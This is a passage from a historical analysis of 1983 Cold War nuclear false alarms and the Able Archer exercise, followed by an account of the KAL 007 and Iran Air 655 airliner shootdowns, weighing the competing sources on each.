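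The procedure grew out of a dispute in the late 1960s between rival missile designers who disagreed about how a nuclear war would be fought. A government commission recommended absorbing an attack and relying on hardened silos to protect enough missiles for retaliation. Planners considered launch on warning but rejected it because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to decide. Satellites could provide separate evidence of an attack, but in Podvig's view they did not give leaders much more time.

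In the early 1980s the military began moving towards launch under attack. Engineers hardened the missiles so they could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. A launch would still have had to wait for the first explosions, which a false alarm could not produce.

"Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. He was less sceptical in 2000, when an article he wrote with Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous". He still admires Petrov, who contradicted a computer system its designers were very proud of, without knowing what would happen if he was wrong. Chatham House, a British research institute, takes a position between Podvig's and the popular one. It credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to the preliminary command, but does not claim that a launch would have followed.

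According to Podvig, the preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. A false alarm alone would not have met those conditions, but the command would have removed one of the barriers to a launch at a moment when Soviet leaders believed they might be under attack.

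### Would Soviet leaders have waited?

Podvig's argument depends on leaders following the procedure. He acknowledges that the system technically allowed them to launch on warning, and says only that doing so would have been extremely risky. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, considered the alarm much more dangerous. "I think that this is the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war," he said, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009).

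Blair's wider work suggests why Soviet leaders might have retaliated without waiting for the first explosions. Blair (2014) argued that each side could easily have killed the other's leaders or cut them off from their forces, and that both governments kept this secret. He therefore dismissed as a "fiction" the idea of stable deterrence based on retaliating after an attack. A leader who expected to be dead or out of contact once the explosions began would have a strong reason to order retaliation before then.

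The declassified studies he cited in that essay concerned the vulnerability of the American leadership, so they are only indirect evidence about the Soviet leadership. Soviet leaders could also issue the preliminary command and then wait without giving up the chance to retaliate, since a reserve post could act if they were killed. How much that reassured them in September 1983 would have depended on which backups were working and whether the leaders trusted them.

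Testimony from former Soviet officials supports both sides. In interviews published by the National Security Archive (2018), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that a launch decision could reach every site in the country in 13 seconds. Such speed would be essential for launch on warning but also useful after the first explosions. Vitalii Tsygichko, a General Staff analyst, said the war plan called for *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* with all silo-based missiles. His interviewer translated this as launch under attack, but other writers use the phrase for launch on warning. It combines the Russian words for a strike that answers an attack and one that meets it on the way.

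The same confusion may affect an article by Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, for the Carnegie Moscow Center (2015). Its English text lists launch on warning as one of three possible kinds of nuclear strike in the Cold War, with the decision based on early-warning data. If that is what Dvorkin meant, a knowledgeable insider contradicts Podvig. But the article describes both superpowers' options in general terms, and an option is not necessarily the preferred plan. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) states that Moscow never explicitly said it would retaliate only after an attack. This is also weak evidence, because the Soviet Union never tried to explain its launch procedures to the United States.

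The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (June 1986) attributes to Soviet planners a strong bias towards pre-emption, which means striking before the enemy has launched anything. The National Security Archive (2025), which published it, wrote that, according to the report, the Soviet Union had a doctrine of launch on warning. That would count strongly against Podvig, but the phrase never appears in the released text, which has many deletions.

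The analysts assumed that a conventional war in Europe was already under way. They expected the Soviets to be most tempted to pre-empt when Soviet-led forces were breaking through NATO's main defences or trying to cross the Rhine, because Soviet planners expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons then. They also judged that the Soviets lacked confidence in their ability to detect NATO's preparations and might miscalculate. Yet even in exercises that began with a sudden conventional attack by hundreds of aircraft, many of them able to carry nuclear weapons, the CIA had never detected Soviet-led forces responding with a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

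This evidence casts doubt on Podvig's broader statement that retaliation was the only mission of the Soviet strategic forces. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles for more than 30 years, also told an American interviewer that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption. But none of this describes how a duty officer or a general secretary would have treated five reported launches in peacetime. A military could plan to strike first in a European war and still wait for explosions before responding to an apparent surprise attack.

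The small number of missiles could have mattered to Petrov's superiors as much as it did to him. Forden and colleagues report that, according to Russian experts, the doctrine for launch under attack required detecting a massive American attack, though some Western analysts believed a smaller one would be enough. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had also considered the possibility of an accident. In January 1983 he warned a West German politician that the person at the nuclear button "could be a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict", and that missiles fired by mistake could lead to war if they fell on Soviet territory. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador to Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who believed an attack could come unexpectedly at any moment.

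The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) reports that Brezhnev, an earlier Soviet leader, trembled when officers asked him to push a launch button in a 1972 exercise, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely only an exercise.

Podvig has the better case about that particular night. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly often, and he found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, the radars would have found nothing when the missiles should have come into view, up to 15 minutes before impact. To launch, leaders would have had to act on a report of five missiles without waiting for the radars. This was very unlikely, but the records that could show how unlikely are not public.

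The most useful document would be the log of the General Staff's command post, which would show whether the duty officer had begun to contact the leadership before Petrov's assessment arrived. The commission's report to the defence minister might contain the same information. The standing orders for 1983 would show whether a launch order required confirmed explosions, and technical documents would show whether the equipment enforced that rule or leaders could ignore it. A less censored version of the CIA report would help less, since it concerns a war in Europe and relies on outside inferences about Soviet intentions. Records of Soviet command exercises could test the rule more directly. If the people playing the leadership regularly ordered a launch before the first simulated explosion, Podvig's account of the procedure would be wrong in practice, and Petrov's report would have mattered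 much more.

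## The Able Archer exercise of November 1983

Six weeks after the false alarm at Serpukhov-15, NATO officers rehearsed the start of a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert around the same time, some with armed aircraft. No satellite or computer had reported an attack. The possible danger was that Soviet officers would mistake the rehearsal for real preparations to strike, and historians still disagree about whether any did.

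### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which staff at different headquarters exchanged messages to practise moving from conventional to nuclear war. NATO's historian, in a summary published in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), dates the exercise to 7-11 November. In the script, "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance), had attacked NATO on 4 November and used chemical weapons two days later. On 7 November the officer playing NATO's supreme commander asked for political guidance on using nuclear weapons. NATO then simulated nuclear strikes on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Orange kept advancing, so the commander requested a second round of strikes, which NATO simulated on the morning of 11 November. The exercise then ended as planned.

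Able Archer was the last part of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of exercises that included real troop movements. In Reforger, an earlier exercise in the series, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Soviet officers did not always distinguish between the exercises. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former deputy head of the General Staff, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer but had considered Autumn Forge and Reforger the most dangerous.

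A British intelligence summary from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, said that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving to nuclear war in the 1983 exercise. In earlier years, the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, the highest stage. This time, messages sent before the exercise moved them up from normal readiness one phase at a time, so anyone listening in could have followed each step. In another change, staff practised moving to an alternate war headquarters in gas masks and chemical suits. Some of them kept referring to B-52 flights as "strikes", which worried an American reviewer because eavesdroppers might have thought the bombers were carrying out nuclear attacks.

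Other changes made the exercise less provocative. NATO's supreme commander had reduced the scripted nuclear exchange. The historian Simon Miles adds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not take part, to signal that the exercise was only a rehearsal.

Historians also dispute whether any weapons moved during the exercise. In letters that Unredacted reprinted as *War Scare* (2017), Nate Jones, who spent years getting the American records released, argued that soldiers had taken missiles to sites in the woods around Ulm and two other West German towns. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replied that none of Jones's evidence placed this in the week of the exercise. The missiles would also have been Pershing 1As, which could not reach the Soviet Union.

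### A tense year

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. That spring, forty American ships simulated all-out war in the Pacific, and Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. In an official history quoted by the National Security Archive (2018), the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, wrote that such operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". In late October American troops invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island where a communist-led faction had just killed the prime minister.

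Washington gave the range of the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany as 1,800 kilometres, but Soviet specialists suspected it was 2,500, enough to reach Moscow. Andropov thought the missiles could arrive in about six minutes. Barrass considers it crucial that the first ones became operational only in December. He argues that an American surprise attack would have begun with these missiles, so the General Staff had little reason to expect one in November.

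### RYaN and the manufacture of warning signs

In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The programme that followed, RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), was an attempt to collect warning signs of a strategic attack systematically. Older Soviet commanders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, when their government had failed to act in time.

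In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of twenty tasks. Officers were to find out about blood banks, civil defence shelters, the activities of church leaders and plans for evacuating ministers. A list from the following year added unusually full car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

Nearly all of these signs can have innocent causes, and anyone who watches for enough of them will always see some. The final list, which was not ready until 1986, had 292. If each had a 2 percent chance of appearing in a given fortnight for innocent reasons, Moscow would have received on average about six signs of war every fortnight in peacetime (292 × 0.02 ≈ 5.8). Two changes in late October 1983 could have been mistaken for preparation for war. Security tightened at American bases because a bomber had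 killed Marines in Beirut, and secret traffic between London and Washington increased because the United States had invaded Grenada, a former British colony.

The KGB's reporting rules made the alarm in Moscow worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. His station ignored the demands until Moscow was clearly serious, and in the summer of 1983 it sent some reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm. Analysts in Moscow could have taken similar reports from several capitals as independent confirmation, although Moscow's own questions had prompted all of the reports. The February instructions also warned that an attack would probably come under the guise of manoeuvres, so the KGB could treat an exercise as a sign of war.

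Miles argues that RYaN could not have caused a war scare because it was unfinished. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The work was going on in a research institute, and its planned computer system still needed major improvement in 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's spymaster, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Soviet leaders are very unlikely to have started a war because of its results. But officers could collect and exaggerate warning signs without a computer, and Kryuchkov also told Wolf that October that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks.

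### Fear of war in Moscow

Writers on Able Archer often merge three claims: that Soviet leaders feared war in general, that some Soviet units prepared for this exercise, and that somebody in Moscow considered striking first. The evidence for the general fear is good, although much of it concerns the longer term. In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough military superiority to win without fighting. Miles cites this as a sign that Andropov did not expect an attack, although in the National Security Archive's fuller translation Andropov then adds, "Maybe I am wrong."

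Former Soviet officials had differing memories of 1983. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, said his colleagues considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, recalled frightening situations but no immediate threat of attack. He thought the KGB exaggerated military matters it did not understand.

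The most quoted Soviet statement appeared in February 1984 in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal. A colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been so realistic that "it was difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparing for large-scale aggression. His sentence included the words "according to Western military observers", so as written it attributes the confusion to Westerners. The National Security Archive quoted those words in 2018 and suggested that they might have been a way for a Soviet officer to criticise his own side, which is possible. It omitted them when it quoted the statement in 2025.

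The article also repeated a warning by Ustinov, the defence minister, that such exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real deployments. He had published it in *Pravda* eight days after Able Archer. Ustinov was describing the whole of Autumn Forge, which he said involved 300,000 people. He also had a motive to sound alarmed, since the West German parliament was about to vote on the Pershing IIs.

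Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that Soviet leaders manufactured much of the alarm to turn people against the missiles. One Kremlin aide later admitted, "we scared our own people." In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, thought Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about war in the near future but very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years.

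### The Soviet alert and Perroots's decision

There is stronger evidence that Soviet forces reacted to the exercise itself. The best single source is *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memorandum Leonard Perroots wrote as he retired from the US Air Force. In 1983 he headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. On 5 November he read an NSA report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

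One squadron got permission to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that its aircraft were carrying a combination of weapons they had never carried before, and that this combination was therefore meant for war.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of his real forces. Perroots said the evidence did not justify it and advised him to keep watching.

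On 2 December the NSA reported that the head of the Soviet Air Forces had also put the whole 4th Air Army, based in Poland, on alert, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet air units facing central Europe had stopped flying too. The American warning system took a week to detect the pause, partly because it overlapped with a weekend and a Soviet holiday. If he had known all this at the time, Perroots wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

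Perroots had a specific reason to worry about what might have happened if he had answered Minter differently. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts expected the West to attack from a stage of readiness called State Orange, which NATO was simulating when Minter asked his question. If American forces had really begun to prepare, the analysts would have seen the signs of attack they were looking for. But Perroots wrote that it was uncertain whether war was "a possibility at all".

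His memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to investigate. The board interviewed more than 75 people and reported in February 1990. Jones, Blanton and Harper published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015), after a 12-year effort to have it released. The board found that the Soviets had flown more than 36 intelligence missions during the exercise, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, and used helicopters to take nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Moving the weapons was a serious step because the Soviet Union normally kept its bombs apart from its aircraft. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

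CIA analysts had been much calmer in 1984. They reasoned that if Moscow had expected an attack, it would have alerted more than selected air units. The board replied that the analysts had never specified what precautions a government that feared attack would take. It also objected that they had given the president one explanation without telling him the consequences if they were wrong, a criticism that holds even if their explanation was right.

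The alert may also have reached beyond the air units. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Strategic Rocket Forces, said his medium-range missiles went on combat alert and his headquarters received updates on the exercise every six or eight hours. Miles accepts that some missile bases raised their readiness but notes that they never approached the level required for war. Officers in the bunkers heard that the alert was for the 7 November holiday.

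Miles's best argument concerns timing. He writes that the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script turned nuclear, when a government that feared a real attack under cover of the exercise would have been most watchful. But the end date is less certain. The board says the flight suspension lasted until the 10th, and Perroots recalled that in about the middle of that week, aerial photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. The start date supports Miles more clearly. The alert began five days before NATO started practising nuclear release, and Barrass describes 2 November as a date the General Staff had set, which sounds more like a planned precaution than a panic.

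Miles is less convincing about Perroots. He argues that the near-war story depends, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky, and that Gordievsky's information changed Perroots's mind. But Perroots wrote that he had spent the six months after the exercise warning colleagues about the alert, before he saw Gordievsky's reports in 1985. He also stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert. The evidence for it comes from signals intelligence, independently of Gordievsky.

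### The fifteen deleted pages

The public learned of Perroots's memorandum in February 2021, when the State Department printed a transcript in its official history of American foreign policy. The volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022. It returned in January 2025 without the 15 pages that contained the transcript and with only a brief note that they had been redacted. Jones disclosed the deletion in *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, published in the *Washington Post* in November 2025. The *Post* compared every volume on the website with an earlier copy and found no other such deletion.

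The department told Jones that it had removed the published transcript because of his lawsuit. He had sued the CIA for a copy of the original memorandum, and the courts ruled that the agency could withhold the memorandum because the CIA "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure". The courts had not ordered anyone to remove the transcript. The department said it was not required to announce the removal.

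The State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021) is still available from the National Security Archive, and its deletion does not show that it concealed a closer brush with war. But historians cannot check the transcript against the original. The deleted pages also contained evidence for the calmer view. Replying to Perroots's memorandum, CIA and warning officials agreed that another officer might have recommended an alert with "serious escalatory consequences", but said the memorandum did not change their strategic judgements. According to a 1988 note, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that neither possibility should influence American policy.

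Reagan's diary suggests otherwise. A week after the exercise, he described the Soviets as "paranoid about being attacked" and thought Washington should assure them that nobody intended to attack. The entry does not mention Able Archer, but it is better evidence than a recollection five years later. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that the exercise may have mattered most for its effect on Reagan, who came to want a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed the Soviets had been frightened.

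### Did anyone consider striking first?

No available evidence shows that Soviet leaders considered attacking first. The National Security Archive, which rejects the idea that the war scare was a myth, acknowledges that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The board came closest to claiming that Soviet leaders considered a first strike when it wrote that some Soviet forces appeared to be "preparing to preempt or counterattack". But preempting and counterattacking are very different, and a squadron can load bombs to retaliate without anyone in Moscow thinking of attacking first.

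Miles adds evidence from inside the Warsaw Pact. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page on Able Archer. Soviet officers listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had held an emergency session over the Korean airliner in September, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters.

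Jones replies that the important conversations took place at Andropov's hospital bed, where nobody kept minutes. But Andropov's guards recalled no emergency visits, and Mikhail Gorbachev, a Politburo member close to him, said the matter never came to his attention. The East German records may also give too calm a picture. The historian Vojtech Mastny, who doubts that the exercise nearly led to war, has pointed out that East Germany's secret police shredded many files in 1989 but spared those that showed its agents as competent or peacemakers. This selective shredding affects the military records less.

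Gordievsky's own evidence is thin. He recalled an urgent KGB telegram of 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Nobody has found the telegram, and KGB officers who were in Washington did not remember it. The Cold War historian Mark Kramer thinks Gordievsky misread a routine report of rumours. If the telegram existed, its false alarm came entirely from people and involved no technical fault.

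Yesin, the missile officer, is probably the best source on how uncertain Soviet commanders were. Miles quotes him as saying they knew that NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a strike. In the version the National Security Archive published, he adds that "of course we couldn't fully eliminate the chance". General Valentin Varennikov wrote that in Zapad 83, a Soviet exercise that year, forces practised striking first after obtaining "reliable data" that the enemy had decided to attack. During Able Archer nobody appears to have had such data, real or false.

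### A false alarm in the same week

One can only guess how Soviet commanders would have treated an alarm like September's during that week. The same fault could not have recurred, because it depended on the sun's position just after the equinox, but another fault might have produced a false report of five missiles. Commanders would still have had several reasons to doubt such a report. Five missiles were far too few for a surprise attack, the radars would have found nothing, and Soviet listeners would have heard only practice messages from NATO.

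An attack would have seemed more likely, because the KGB had named exercises as a probable cover and Soviet crews were already sitting beside armed aircraft. Yesin was fairly sure that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, was in his protected command post at the climax of the exercise. Ogarkov could have contacted the other leaders sooner than a duty officer could in September. But he would also have known more about what NATO was doing, which might have made him more sceptical. Andropov was seriously ill, so a conference call with him might have been slow.

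A launch would still have been very unlikely, since it would have meant acting on an unconfirmed report of five missiles. The General Staff might more plausibly have issued the preliminary command or extended the alert to more of its missiles. If it had done either by 5 November and American intelligence had noticed, Perroots would have found it much harder to tell Minter to wait. Minter might then have raised the readiness of his forces, giving KGB officers real American preparations to report to Moscow.

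## Airliners shot down under military tension, 1983 and 1988

No false alarm of a nuclear attack has led to a launch, but two airliner disasters show, on a smaller scale, how error and tension can together lead to an attack. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing 269 people. On 3 July 1988 an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290. In both cases, armed forces expecting a hostile aircraft mistook an airliner for one and had only minutes to correct the mistake.

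### Korean Air Lines 007

Flight 007 left Anchorage, Alaska, for Seoul and soon began to stray north of its route. The autopilot on its Boeing 747 could either hold a compass heading or follow a route stored in the navigation computers. If the pilots selected the stored route when the aircraft was more than about 7.5 nautical miles from it, the autopilot would keep holding the heading. Flight 007 kept a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees until the attack. Either the pilots never selected the stored route, or they did so after the aircraft had drifted too far from it.

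The evidence for this comes from the flight recorders, which Soviet divers recovered in 1983 but Moscow did not hand over for almost ten years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, could then finish its inquiry. The *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* in ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993) reports no sign that the crew noticed the deviation in more than five hours. ICAO's governing council published the report without endorsing it, according to a British telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993).

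According to *A Shot in the Dark*, the captain was a former air force pilot with more than 10,600 flying hours, over half of them on the 747, so inexperience does not explain the error. Fatigue may have contributed, since this was a long overnight flight that crews disliked. Sayle (1993), in *Closing the File on Flight 007*, reports that the aircraft was 360 miles off course by the time it reached Sakhalin Island, north of Japan.

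Soviet controllers had some reason to expect an American military aircraft. That night an RC-135, a four-engined reconnaissance plane, had been flying off the Kamchatka Peninsula, where the United States expected a Soviet missile test. The airliner approached over the same stretch of sea and then crossed Kamchatka, which had a missile submarine base. The controllers mistook it for the RC-135, which had returned to its base in the Aleutian Islands before the airliner reached Sakhalin.

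Soviet air-defence officers were also under pressure not to let an intruder escape. When American naval aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island during the Pacific exercise that spring, Soviet fighters failed to intercept them, and Moscow reprimanded officers in the Far East. On the night of flight 007, fighters tried for about half an hour to intercept the airliner over Kamchatka and failed again. When it approached Sakhalin nearly an hour later, commanders there had less than half an hour before it would be over the sea again.

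Soviet air defence forces left several ways of identifying the airliner untried, including calling it on the international distress frequency. Some officers suggested that it might be civilian, but General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded the local fighter base, dismissed the idea because the aircraft had crossed Kamchatka without identifying itself. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, reported that its navigation lights were on, which was odd for a spy plane. He fired warning bursts from his cannon, but he had no tracer shells, so the airliner's crew could see little in the dark and never knew he was there. Osipovich then fired two missiles, at least one of which hit. ICAO could not establish whether the airliner was still in Soviet airspace at that moment.

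Later that month Kryuchkov, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, told the East German security minister that the Soviets would not have fired if they had known it was a passenger plane. "But everything pointed in the other direction," he said, according to a record quoted by Miles. His claim that they would not have fired is believable because he was speaking privately to an ally, but the navigation lights and the doubts in the command centres contradict his claim that everything pointed the other way.

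The officers on Sakhalin feared that a spy plane would escape, not that it would attack them, so the shootdown was a case of mistaken identity rather than a false alarm in the strict sense. It also worsened the wider crisis three weeks before the satellite alarm at Serpukhov-15. The crew of the *Vincennes*, by contrast, believed they were under attack.

### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

In 1988 American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. One of them, the *Vincennes*, carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that could track hundreds of ships and aircraft at once. Aegis also recorded radar measurements and many of the operators' button presses, so the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could reconstruct much of the shootdown to the second. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into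 the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report, with reviews by General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The system kept no retrievable data on what the captain and his closest advisers called up on their displays. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that no one taped the crew's internal voice circuits either. What operators told each other is therefore known only from their memories.

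The crew had several reasons to expect trouble. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly fired missiles at another American warship, the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had reprimanded the *Stark*'s captain for failing to defend his ship. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft. Intelligence reports warned of a possible Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Local instructions also required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist later ordered this guidance corrected.

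At 10:13 a.m. Iranian time on 3 July, the *Vincennes* and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats. One group of boats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter about half an hour earlier. Captain Will Rogers had set his main display to follow the boats and relied on his officers to tell him about aircraft.

At 10:17, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The *Vincennes* detected it 47 nautical miles away and gave it the track number 4474. The identification supervisor checked an airline timetable, but the late flight did not match it.

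At 10:18, another frigate, the *Sides*, also tracking the aircraft, reported it over the ships' shared data link as number 4131. The *Vincennes* adopted that number in place of its own, 4474, which was then free for another aircraft.

At 10:20, the identification supervisor saw a signal that seemed to come from an F-14. When a ship sends a radio query, an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 always answered in Mode III with code 6760, but the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

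The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment accepted replies only from a set range, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He left it on the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning allowed radio signals to travel unusually far along the surface of the sea, so a signal from a parked aircraft could have reached his equipment. The Mode II signal did not return, but the supervisor had announced a possible F-14 and another operator had added that label to the large display.

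In the same minute, a round jammed in the forward gun. The *Vincennes* turned hard at 30 knots so its aft gun could fire on the boats, and books and equipment fell from the consoles.

At 10:21, Rogers's air-warfare officer told the force commander in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. The commander agreed but ordered a warning first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the report. On the *Vincennes*, an officer who had been watching the aircraft's slow climb said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

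At 10:22, the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark, and Rogers held fire because it was emitting no military radar signals. The Aegis recordings show it climbing through about 10,000 feet, but several operators later remembered it as already descending.

At 10:23 the airliner was 15 miles from the ship, at 11,000 feet and still climbing. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, used every pause on the circuit to report its range, and soon he also reported that its altitude was falling. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer who had to assign a missile had only on-the-job training for the post. He kept pressing buttons, but the Aegis system rejected his inputs because he had not yet selected a weapon.

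At 10:24:05, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship and hit the airliner eight miles away, at 13,500 feet. The airliner had climbed throughout its flight and stayed in its air corridor. About three minutes and 40 seconds had passed since Rogers first learned of a possible threat.

### Scenario fulfilment

The mistaken F-14 report has a plausible technical explanation, but the reports of a descent are harder to explain. Crist concluded that the petty officer could not have been reading his own console, because it would have shown the altitude steadily rising. Drawing on analysis by Navy medical specialists he had called in, Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit an event they already expect. On this account, the petty officer became convinced after the Mode II report that he was watching an F-14 attack, and he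 perceived a descent because an attacking fighter would come down towards the ship.

The *Sides*, which was 18 miles away and not fighting gunboats, offers a rough comparison. Two of her crew judged the same aircraft to be an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims, though the officer they said they told did not remember hearing it. Another officer saw it at 11,000 feet, decided that it was no threat to the *Sides*, and turned his attention elsewhere. This is consistent with stress having affected the *Vincennes* crew, but the aircraft was also not heading towards the *Sides*, so her officers had less reason to fear it.

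Rogers rejected the theory. In his 1992 book, quoted by Roberts, he cites a draft report by a medical team that visited the ship. The team considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people would have the same distorted perception while watching separate displays. This would be a strong objection if the five had reached their conclusions independently, but Crowe doubted that they had. They shared voice circuits, so one man's repeated reports could have shaped what the others saw or later remembered. One radar operator recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at ten miles and told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Aegis had recorded almost 13,000 feet at that range. The airliner fell through 7,800 feet after the missiles hit, and Fogarty used this to explain another crew member's memory of the same figure.

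Fogarty also suggested that the petty officer may have read out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his screen. A range falling from 11 to 10 to 9 miles could sound like an aircraft descending from 11,000 to 9,000 feet. This explanation is simpler because it does not require the whole crew to have misperceived anything, but it does not account for why some operators remembered a descent beginning at 20 miles or more.

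Roberts objects that the theory came to be treated as fact without new evidence. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Two months later, five psychologists told Congress that human failings under stress had clearly contributed, although they based this on their reading of the official reports. Congress then funded a programme on decision-making under stress, and the programme's researchers cited the *Vincennes* as an example. Scenario fulfilment remains plausible for the petty officer, but the evidence that it affected the whole crew is weak.

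### The reassigned track number

Dotterway (1992), whose *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* Roberts summarises, argued that some of the crew really did see a descending aircraft, because the track numbers of the airliner and an American A-6 attack plane had been confused. The A-6 was descending far to the south-east.

Fogarty's own timeline partly supports her. At 10:21 a British warship gave the airliner's old number, 4474, to a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A minute later, someone called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. When the crew of the *Vincennes* reported the shooting, they gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though Aegis had recorded about 385. The similarity between 445 and 448 may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if somebody had read the wrong aircraft's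 data.

The official report denies that a track-number problem occurred, because no two aircraft had the number 4131 at once. That doesn't answer Dotterway's argument, since the number that passed from one aircraft to another was 4474. A better objection is that the most insistent reports of descent came after Aegis had dropped 4474. It did so about 40 seconds after the operator called the number up, by about 10:23:45. The confusion could have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, but it can hardly explain all the later reports.

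### Displays and command

Leaked findings initially blamed the sailors and cleared the equipment, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But the equipment made accurate measurements hard to use under pressure. The large screens could not show live altitude, which appeared as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. Operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The transponder equipment did not follow the aircraft an operator had selected, and a track's number could change within a minute.

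Crowe insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens and separating vital information from the rest. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

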